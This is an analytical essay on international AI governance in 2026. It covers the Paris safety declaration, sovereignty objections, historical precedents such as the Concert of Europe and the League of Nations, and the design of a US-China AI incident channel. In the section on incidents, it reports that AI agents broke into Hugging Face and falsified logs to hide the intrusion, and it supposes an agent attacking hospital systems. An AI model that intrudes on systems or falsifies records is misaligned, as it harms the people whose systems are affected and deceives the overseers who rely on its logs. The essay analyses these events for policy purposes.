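France, Britain and Japan did not join the September call when it appeared, but they signed a different text on 9 November. President Emmanuel Macron had brought together about 50 participants by video, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. No official EU representatives took part, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Six states signed at first, but the version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

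The declaration's wording is much safer for a government that fears outside authority, because it leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", who may set their own or recognise someone else's. The September signatories had imagined an institution that could enable verification, whereas the Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help.

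The companies accepted more definite duties than the governments did. They committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company can easily argue that it already does enough. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

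CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It sets no penalties. Its requirement that companies be able to shut a model down could still improve safety if they would otherwise have neglected this, but the text does not show how many already had such mechanisms.

Britain hopes to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has described the country as a possible "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He wants world leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four principles:

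- Humans stay in control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts can assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, including through science and medicine.

National regulators could apply all four without an international agency, so the proposal avoids a direct clash with the American request to the G20. But it leaves open how one government would know that another was enforcing them. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, expects to propose international technical standards for discussion, and these might fill in some of the missing detail. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Burnham told MPs that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". Almost any leader could endorse that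 statement, and the extent of agreement will become clearer when negotiators have to define "control".

### Four kinds of sovereignty objection

The positions above combine four objections that call for different answers. A government may raise several of them in one speech.

The American argument is mostly that no foreign or international body should have final authority over AI within a country. Krasner calls this exclusion of outside authority Westphalian sovereignty. States do not always insist on it, even for AI. EU members have accepted common AI legislation, and the European Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models against companies in their territory. Unlike the United States and China, however, EU members vote on their common legislation and share courts and a market.

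A state can object to **intrusion** even when outsiders have no power to decide anything. It may worry that inspectors would learn military secrets or that a company's trade secrets would reach a competitor. Governments have said less about this in public than about global governance, probably because they have not yet had to respond to a detailed inspection plan. But they have already written protections into what they agreed. They excluded military AI from the Global Dialogue, and the Paris signatories promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings. Intrusion will probably become a much larger issue once negotiators move from principles to verification.

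**Dependence** is the fear that another state could cut off or reshape a technology that a country needs, and it is prominent in Europe. In June, two Dutch members of parliament, Klos and Dassen, argued in a motion that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions (*Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, 2026). In a joint text, France and the Netherlands called for European action to develop frontier models and secure access to them (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch government also aims to strengthen international norms for safe AI, according to NL Digital Government, and it signed both autumn statements. A government can therefore want both more independence and more international rules.

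The fourth objection is **unequal treatment**. Fu Cong raised it in his complaint about rich countries, and Fidan did so in arguing that the world will trust AI only if every country has the scientific capacity to evaluate it. Speaking for the G77, a large group of developing countries, Iraq asked the Global Dialogue to take meaningful steps on disparities in infrastructure and skills. The September call seems to anticipate the objection, since it asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries". A training limit would make the objection stronger. If it froze the present ranking, states without a frontier developer could reasonably suspect that safety was an excuse for keeping them behind.

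The table gives one clause that might meet each objection and one that would probably miss it.

| Objection | A clause that might meet it | A clause that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside authority | Each state enforces the common limit through its own regulator | The same international regulator moves from the UN to the G20 |
| Intrusion | Inspectors may see only a short list of agreed facts | The host state gets a vote on the inspectorate's budget |
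| Dependence | Suppliers give long notice before they cut off access | The agreement forbids foreign inspectors |
| Unequal treatment | The same duties apply to every state above a capability threshold, and poorer states get help with evaluation | Every state may speak at an annual meeting but has no share in decisions |

Some of these answers conflict. An agency in which every country has an equal vote would help with unequal treatment but strengthen the American objection to outside authority. A small agreement between the states with frontier developers would be easier to reconcile with that objection, but it would confirm the suspicion elsewhere that AI is reserved for rich countries. Promises of access to advanced models could reduce European fears of dependence, but the supplier would give up some control over its exports. Whoever designs an agreement therefore has to decide whose objections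 could stop it from working.

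## Choosing which states must take part

An agreement on frontier AI could have three kinds of membership. The leading AI powers could form a concert, a small group of great powers that consult before acting and restrain themselves by agreement, without a central authority. Every state could join a universal body, as nearly all have joined the United Nations. Or a coalition of willing states could go ahead without the leading powers. Governments have tried all three, mostly in dealing with war and weapons. The record suggests that an agreement needs the states whose conduct it is meant to govern, and that these states stay only if they can accept its terms.

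### The Concert of Europe, 1815–1853

In November 1815, after defeating Napoleon's France and redrawing the map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed the Quadruple Alliance. They promised to uphold the peace treaty with France in its opening articles, which were printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. Under Article VI they also agreed to meet from time to time to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. An encyclopedia entry, *Concert of Europe*, calls this article "a slender thread on which to weave a century's diplomacy". The four powers set up no court, secretariat or voting rule.

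The first meeting under Article VI, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, dealt with France, the defeated power. France still owed 265 million francs under the peace, according to papers in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The allies withdrew their army of occupation and admitted France to their meetings. Tsar Alexander I of Russia also proposed a general alliance with stronger duties, which Britain resisted. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) quotes a British memorandum from the meeting. According to the memorandum, any state might resent a breach of the treaties and act on it, but none had a positive obligation to do so.

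Revolutions in Spain and Naples in 1820 forced the allies to decide what their alliance was for. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, answered in a cabinet minute that May, *Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*. He wrote that the allies had united to free Europe from French military rule and protect the peace that followed, and had never intended "an Union for the Government of the World". Britain would act against actual danger, but not on "abstract and speculative Principles of Precaution". The fuller extract in Hansard shows that he also advised against a formal conference on the Spanish revolution, preferring confidential messages between governments because they would cause less alarm in Spain.

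At Troppau that autumn, however, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene in any state where a revolution had overthrown the government and threatened the stability of Europe. Castlereagh rejected this claim in January 1821, in a letter that Hansard printed as *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*. He objected that the principle would break Britain's fundamental laws and give the allies "a supremacy incompatible with the rights of other states". But he accepted that Austria had a special interest in Naples, and he did not oppose its intervention there as long as it sought no territory. He added that the disagreement did not affect the alliance on other subjects.

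Castlereagh's distinction matters for AI because many of the worst harms people fear from it have not happened. A concert on his terms could respond to a serious incident, but it would struggle to limit training on the basis of what a future model might do.

The Belgian revolt of 1830 threatened the settlement, since the powers had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. Tsar Nicholas I mobilised troops to help the Dutch king, but they could reach him only through Prussia. France warned that it would resist a Prussian intervention, and Prussia, unwilling to fight alone, blocked the Russian march. France did not try to annex part of Belgium because its government expected this to mean war with the rest of Europe.

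The five powers met in London, promised to seek no territory or exclusive influence, and imposed a separation on the Dutch and the Belgians. When the Dutch attacked in August 1831, a French army drove them out. France then asked for a small change to the border, but dropped the request when Britain objected and settled for the demolition of several border forts. The Dutch king held out until 1839, when a treaty confirmed Belgium as an independent and permanently neutral state.

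A year later, in July 1840, four of the Concert's five powers agreed terms without France, which was backing the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan. France mobilised nearly half a million soldiers, but its king refused to fight and forced out his prime minister. In July 1841 France signed a new convention with the other four and resumed its place in the Concert.

The arrangement broke down over the Ottoman Empire, where British and Russian interests conflicted but the settlement of 1815 did not apply. Russia invaded Ottoman territory in 1853, and Britain and France defeated it in the Crimean War. The peace terms barred Russian warships from the Black Sea. Russia, which had been the settlement's main defender on the continent, now wanted to overturn it.

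Slantchev shows the effect by comparing two crises over Schleswig, a duchy that both Denmark and German nationalists claimed. In 1848 Russia, with British and French support, warned Prussia against invading Denmark, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864 Russia gave no such warning, and Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out.

### Did the Concert restrain anyone?

Scholars disagree about why the great powers avoided war with one another for almost four decades. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that concerts arise only after a major war against a state that tried to dominate the others. The victors, he says, fear another such war and are used to working together, and their regular meetings make cheating harder. The historian Paul Schroeder thinks the change went deeper, and that statesmen learned from the Napoleonic Wars to accept common rules, respect one another's rights,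 and give up the eighteenth-century habit of seizing territory whenever they could.

Korina Kagan doubts that the Concert had much effect. She studied how the powers dealt with the decline of the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and found a good deal of ordinary power politics. She concludes, in a passage that the political scientist Dan Lindley quotes, that her findings deprive institutionalism, the view that international institutions can restrain states, "of its strongest case in the security area". Lindley takes a middle position. He finds that the meetings gave the powers better information about one another, though they often used it to make more effective threats. This still reduced the risk of war by miscalculation.

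Slantchev attributes the peace to a self-enforcing Concert, in which each power preferred to keep the settlement as long as the others did. Britain and Russia, the two strongest, had obtained most of what they wanted at Vienna. France and Prussia would have liked changes, but any territory they might seize mattered to some group of states strong enough to stop them. No state had a general duty to help, so the states with the most at stake acted.

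Successful deterrence is hard to prove because nothing happens. Slantchev therefore looks for probes, small challenges that a state drops once it sees how others react. France's attempt to change the Belgian border and its retreat over Egypt both fit this description.

Kagan's evidence comes from the region that the settlement left out, where Slantchev would also expect the least restraint. The Greek revolt against Ottoman rule, which began in 1821, is hard for both to explain. Alexander did not go to war, although no coalition would have formed to stop him. His successor Nicholas went to war in 1828, and the Concert did not prevent it. But Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, finds that Russia passed up a chance to topple the Ottoman Empire in 1829. He concludes that the balance of power restrained Russia, Prussia and France, and that they also restrained themselves.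 Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, Kyle Lascurettes also disputes the sceptical reading and gives more credit to common institutions and a sense of shared identity.

The powers evidently did hold back at times, but the strongest did so partly by choice. This is a problem for anyone designing an AI agreement, because they cannot produce the change of outlook Schroeder describes on demand and should not wait for the war that Jervis's account requires. Humphreys points out in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* that Jervis's condition seems to rule out building a concert to prevent a great-power war.

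Slantchev's account is more useful to negotiators, since they can try to arrange benefits and threats so that each side prefers to comply. He is pessimistic himself, however, because the victors of 1815 could redistribute power by redrawing borders, and nobody can redistribute most sources of power that way today. The 1815 settlement also adapted badly to economic change. Prussia received land on the Rhine that few people valued at the time, and it took fifty years for that land to become the basis of Prussian industry, whereas the balance of AI capabilities can shift within months.

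### The League of Nations and the veto

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1920 as an organisation for states in general. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, protected sovereignty by requiring every member represented at a meeting of the Council or the Assembly to agree to a decision, except on procedure and a few other matters. When either body reported on a dispute under Article 15, the votes of the disputing states did not count.

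In September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-run railway in Manchuria, blamed it on China, and used it as a pretext for occupying the region. In October the League Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw its troops, but Japan cast the vote against, which under the procedure then in use deprived the resolution of legal force. The League sent a commission of inquiry, and in February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. This time Japan's vote could not block the decision, but Japan had by then set up a puppet state in Manchuria, and no great power wanted to take on the burden of removing it. In March Japan announced that it would leave the League.

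Unanimity mattered even less when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. About fifty members of the League of Nations banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying Italian goods. They did not ban oil, which the Italian army needed, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Britain and France hoped for Italian support against Germany. The United States, the largest oil producer, had never joined the League, so American companies could have undercut an oil ban. Italy took the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, the members lifted their sanctions that July, and Italy left the League in 1937.

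Germany had already announced its departure in October 1933. The members expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland, which left Britain and France as the only great powers still in the League. A different voting rule would have helped the League over Manchuria in 1931, but its members would still have lacked the will to enforce a decision. Britain had foreseen this difficulty with collective enforcement in its memorandum of 1818.

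The founders of the United Nations gave the great powers a reason to stay. A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. None of the five has left. To keep them in, other states accept that the Council cannot act against any of the five. In 1950 the Council could recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. When he returned that August, he could again veto such measures.

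A veto also does little to restrain a great power that acts alone. Slantchev cites the UN Security Council's failure to restrain the United States before the 2003 Iraq War as evidence that powerful states will not give up their special interests for a common good that others define.

An AI body with American and Chinese vetoes could set testing standards or coordinate a response to a criminal group, but it could not stop a training run in either country if that country's government objected. Its founders could partly make up for this by letting members veto orders but not the publication of technical findings. A government would then keep final authority over its own developers, but it could not prevent others from learning what experts had concluded.

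### A coalition without the leading powers

States that agree can write strict rules quickly if they don't need the consent of those who disagree. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 bans the weapons completely, but no state that has them has joined. The coalition behind the September 2026 call on frontier AI likewise includes neither the United States nor China. Such a group may influence outsiders through shared standards or access to its markets, but its rules do not bind them.

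| Membership | What it can do | How it tends to fail | Suitable work on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | Bring the decisive states together quickly and in private | A leading member becomes dissatisfied, or the members impose their wishes on others | Limits on training, warnings between rivals |
| Universal body | Give every state a voice and spread common standards | Members water down decisions, or will not pay to enforce them | Scientific assessment, help for poorer states |
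| Coalition without the leading powers | Agree on detailed rules among willing states | The main developers are outside its reach | Draft texts, shared testing methods, pilot schemes for incident reports |

Governments can combine these memberships. The Security Council, for example, is a small group of great powers inside a universal organisation. Similarly, the two leading AI powers could agree on limits while a wider body assessed the evidence.

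### Could the United States and China form a concert?

The European case suggests that a concert requires a small group of states that share a fear, accept the existing order, and habitually consult one another before acting.

Two states host nearly all the leading AI developers, so a concert over AI could be very small. But two members may be too few. In the Concert of Europe, France deterred Prussia over Belgium, and the other powers deterred France. In a concert of two, the victim of a breach would have to respond largely alone, and the other state might see that response as ordinary rivalry.

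Private companies make it harder to choose which states must take part, because a government may not control its AI developers as the tsar controlled his army. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, observes that private companies make the most consequential decisions outside China's state-directed laboratories. Britain founded its AI institute with £100 million over two years, which the report says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. A government could therefore consult its rival in good faith and still be wrong about what its own developers were doing. Before joining a concert, it would need the power to demand reports from them and stop a training run. Companies could attend the technical meetings, but full membership would give them a say over the limits meant to restrain them.

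The leading AI powers have only some fears in common. Müller explains in *The Concert of Europe* that the great powers feared revolution because unrest in small states tended to draw them in and set them against each other. The four allies of 1815 also all feared the same country. Washington and Beijing could both fear a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, or a system that nobody can control, but a large part of what each fears is that the other will get ahead. Wilkinson and colleagues describe superintelligence as both a prize for the winner and an existential risk for the loser, and a government that sees it this way has a reason to speed up even if it thinks the technology is dangerous.

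China does not accept the existing order in AI. Its diplomats condemn American restrictions on technology, and it has a much smaller share of the world's AI compute than the United States. A limit that froze present shares would put China in the position of France after 1815, but France accepted that position after losing a war, and China has suffered no such defeat. The United States, by contrast, is satisfied with its lead and may see little need for an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that it has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Slantchev considers the Vienna system's gravest defect to be that it needed Russia more than Russia needed it, and any AI concert would have the same weakness towards the United States.

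Consultation before action is the easiest condition to meet. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI, and the quiet messages that Castlereagh preferred to formal conferences would suit them. But in the 1820s Alexander delayed a war he could have won while he sought his allies' approval. Neither government has offered to hold back a model while it consults the other.

On this evidence, the United States and China could manage a concert for exchanging warnings and discussing incidents. A concert to limit AI training would need a bargain that gave China a benefit it lacks today and gave the United States a reason to care whether the arrangement survived.

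### Rules made by two for everyone

The obvious objection to a concert is that a few powerful states decide matters that affect everybody. Slantchev writes that the European powers usually imposed the terms when they settled disputes between weaker states, and that their word for this, "mediation", was a misnomer. Austria crushed revolts in Italy with the approval or tolerance of the other powers. More recently, developing countries suffered from the financial crisis of 2007–08 but had little influence over the financial rules that followed, as Wilkinson and colleagues note.

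Defenders of a concert can reply that two governments do not need other countries' consent to restrain themselves. If the United States and China limited their training runs, other countries would face less danger without taking on any obligations. Jennifer Mitzen argues in *Power in Concert* that states can govern jointly without giving up their sovereignty, and that a forum has some influence on its members because others expect them to act consistently with what they said there. A universal body would be fairer, but it would not make anyone safer if the leading developers' governments ignored it.

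This reply works as long as the members regulate only themselves, but it fails if they also restrict chip exports or forbid other states to train models above a threshold the members have already passed. Castlereagh drew much the same line when he accepted an alliance to protect a settlement but not one to supervise other countries. An AI concert could make itself more acceptable by publishing its reasons, reporting to the UN Dialogue, and setting conditions for new members to join. The allies admitted France just three years after defeating it, which suggests that a concert need not stay closed.

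### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only when the costs of inaction grow too large to ignore. They don't want a crisis, and they accept that many crises lead to bad rules or none. But they argue that a severe one can weaken vetoes and shorten decisions. From past cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting governance in these conditions:

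- The problem is clear and undeniable.
- The harm falls equally on all the major powers.
- The affected sector already trusts technical experts.
- Institutions for coordination already exist.

The financial crisis met these conditions. Banks failed in several major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already worked together. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system, and regulators agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

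In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The attack led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks, but it produced little international governance because no institution had the authority or a plan for it. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. Their later Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments non-binding.

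An AI crisis might look more like COVID-19 than like the financial crisis. A harmful model would probably come from one company in one country, so the rival government could blame that country. If the accident also revealed a powerful new capability, some officials would want to copy that capability.

Governments can still reach agreement when harm is unequal. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 began in one country, and within five months governments had adopted conventions on early warning and assistance. Those conventions left states free to run their reactors much as before. A crisis may therefore persuade governments to share warnings without persuading them to accept deep limits.

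The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early and rather weak test. It helped prompt the September call, but it did not lead the American or Chinese government to take part. The incident was too small to refute Wilkinson and colleagues' argument, and it met few of their conditions.

The claim that progress needs a crisis is too strong as a general rule, because its proponents' own evidence includes an agreement reached without a sudden disaster. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. A draft led by the United States had existed for years before enough governments supported it. The claim is more plausible for a strict limit on frontier AI, because the United States and China poorly meet the conditions for a concert.

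Preparation would help in either case, because a serious accident would leave little time to settle definitions, and governments lose interest as other problems arise. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in separate parts, so that governments can pick the parts that fit the emergency. They also recommend technical contacts and clear mandates for AI institutes. The September signatories could do most of the drafting before the United States or China agrees to anything, provided they leave both governments room to change the text.

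## Opening talks between rivals

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a standing line through which governments warn each other of dangerous events involving AI. Rivals often begin with such steps because sharing information is easier for them than accepting limits. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same in the 1960s and 1970s, and their agreements settled details that the new one still leaves open.

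### From Geneva to the September summit

The American and Chinese presidents first agreed to official talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Chinese officials valued AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks.

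No second round followed before President Biden left office. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, but *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the subject one sentence, after an account of the trade negotiations. The American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

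Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and each government published its own list of results afterwards. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
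|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No agreement on terms |
| Military crisis communication | Not listed | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |

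Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported. The disagreement over wording could affect what the channel covers. Most specialists reserve the new term for systems far beyond human ability, so a Chinese official could argue that a fairly simple program that broke into a power company was not an "SI incident". Negotiators can avoid this problem by listing the events that require a warning instead of relying on either name.

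The two governments also describe the purpose of the dialogue differently. Kratsios accepts the dialogue only if it does not lead to global governance. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The governments can meet without settling this difference, but it will come up as soon as one of them proposes including other countries.

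### What happened in November

Before the two presidents met again, Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In September he had mentioned possibly discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

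Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day, Bessent reported a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The leaders could have included it in the joint statement that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, which covered nuclear risk reduction among other subjects.

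Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differ in scope. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later says that no major operation should be "launched" without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then chose each target, the general's order would satisfy the last description, but the system's choices might violate the first.

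The word "involved" is just as vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer who had ten seconds to approve a strike would be involved, but might exercise very little judgment. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

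In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. The 2026 understanding covers many more decisions, but if the Chinese government later denied that Xi had accepted it, American officials could point only to what one of them had told a television interviewer.

By early December, the armed forces had made the most concrete progress. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November, and naval officers discussed unsafe encounters in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Disagreements among American officials slowed work on the promised military memorandum. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

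The AI channel still had no public definition of an incident, and neither government had announced who would answer a message or how quickly. In September, Berkowitz had noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

### Why information costs less sovereignty than restraint

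A state that opens an incident channel keeps all its powers. Its companies may train the same models, its officials decide what to send, and no outsider can give them orders. This explains how two governments with such different views of global governance could both accept one. It also fits the Chinese government's stated terms for the relationship. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement supplied by Chinese state media, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined those terms as equality between the two countries and respect for each other's sovereignty.

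Using the channel risks exposing secrets. If American officials warned Beijing about a runaway agent, they might reveal what an American model could do, which servers it used, or how they had detected the agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

As Triolo points out, both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Doing so would strengthen each government's domestic sovereignty.

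The military understanding is different in kind because it involves restraint by each state. If negotiators defined it precisely, it would limit how fast each side's weapons could act, and China's armed forces have sought an advantage from that speed. At present it places little restriction on either state, largely because nobody has defined it.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

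During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The following June, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum on a direct communications link, which became known as the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders can read a written message carefully and translators are less likely to make mistakes.

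The short memorandum set out a cable route from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government would write in its own language, keep its end working continuously, and deliver messages promptly to its leader. But it did not define an emergency or require either government to send a message.

The hotline's first serious test was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. This probably made a misunderstanding less likely, though nobody can know what Soviet commanders would have concluded without the message. Two days later Kosygin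 used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Lindley observed the same mixture of reassurance and threat in the Concert of Europe.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Their existing hotline had not obliged them to do so.

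The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by regulating conduct. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing one another for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Ships watching a foreign vessel had to stay far enough away not to hinder it. The navies also agreed to use standard signals and to give about three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. They would report collisions through their naval attachés and meet every year to review what had happened.

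American naval officials reported fewer serious incidents in the following years. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets operated close together in the Mediterranean without a major collision. But relations had also improved by 1972, so these results cannot be attributed to the agreement alone.

The agreement's limits became clear in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States claimed a right of passage through those waters, but the Soviet Union regarded them as its territory and the American route as a border violation. The agreement covered conduct on the high seas and could not settle a dispute about sovereignty. AI incidents will usually occur in networks on some state's territory, so negotiators would face this problem much more often.

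| Arrangement | What it specified | Duty to warn | Limits on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Equipment, routes, languages and delivery to leaders | None | None |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Which incidents required notice | Immediate | Each side had to try to make its own weapon harmless |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Signals, notice of dangerous activities, annual reviews | Yes, for dangerous activities and collisions | No simulated attacks or hindering of ships |
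| US-China AI channel, 2026 | A channel for "incidents" | None made public | None |

### One incident, step by step

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

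Suppose an AI agent enters a hospital network in Chengdu, disables the appointment system and starts moving towards the computers that control drug doses. The traffic comes from rented servers in Ohio. The agent might be a company's failed experiment, a criminal's tool, a stolen model or an American intelligence operation. At first nobody in Beijing knows which, and perhaps nobody in Washington does either.

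The hospital has to tell China's national cyber authority, which tells the Chinese duty officer for the channel. In the United States, the duty officer needs quick answers from the cloud company that owns the servers, the customer who rented them and the developer of the model. The officer also has to ask the military and intelligence agencies. If any of these agencies conceals an operation, the officer could unknowingly send a false denial, and the Chinese side would have little reason to believe the next one. A denial of government involvement should therefore carry the name of a senior official with the authority to check.

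Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Duty officers could normally handle an incident at one hospital, but they should tell the leaders if patients die or the agent spreads to other hospitals.

**What they report, and by when.** The following deadlines are illustrative.

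| Time limit | Who sends it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the Chinese duty officer learns of the intrusion | China | When it began, the kind of target, the danger to patients, and the server addresses |
| 1 hour later | United States | Confirmation of receipt, whether it already knew, and whom it is asking |
| 6 hours after the first notice | United States | Who rents the servers, whether the agent has stopped, who seems to control it, and how sure officials are |
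| 24 hours after the first notice | Both | Relevant records, other affected networks, and any remaining danger |
| 30 days after the first notice | Both | What caused the incident and what they will change |

If the American developer discovers the problem before the hospital does, the United States should send the first notice, within the same one-hour limit. "Control unknown" should be an acceptable answer, because a firm deadline otherwise encourages officials to guess. The rules should say that a notice is not an admission of responsibility. The messages can identify servers and times without explaining the software flaw that the agent exploited, since those details would help the other side attack someone else. The hospital should not have to wait for any of these steps before disconnecting its computers.

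An attacker could use the channel to call a deliberate operation an accident, so Chinese officials should give most weight to details they can check. American officials might report an intrusion in a second hospital that the Chinese authorities had not noticed, or give the minute at which the cloud company will shut the servers down. If the second intrusion exists and the traffic stops on time, the message becomes more credible, though this is not proof, because an attacker can also stop its own attack. Since agents may falsify the logs they can reach, both sides should compare the hospital's records with those the cloud company keeps separately.

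A message helps more when an attacker is less likely to fake it. Suppose Chinese officials think an attack and an accident equally likely, and believe the American government would send a prompt, checkable notice 80% of the time after an accident and 20% of the time as cover for an attack. When the notice arrives, their estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. If an attacker could send an equally convincing notice 70% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.8), or about 47%.

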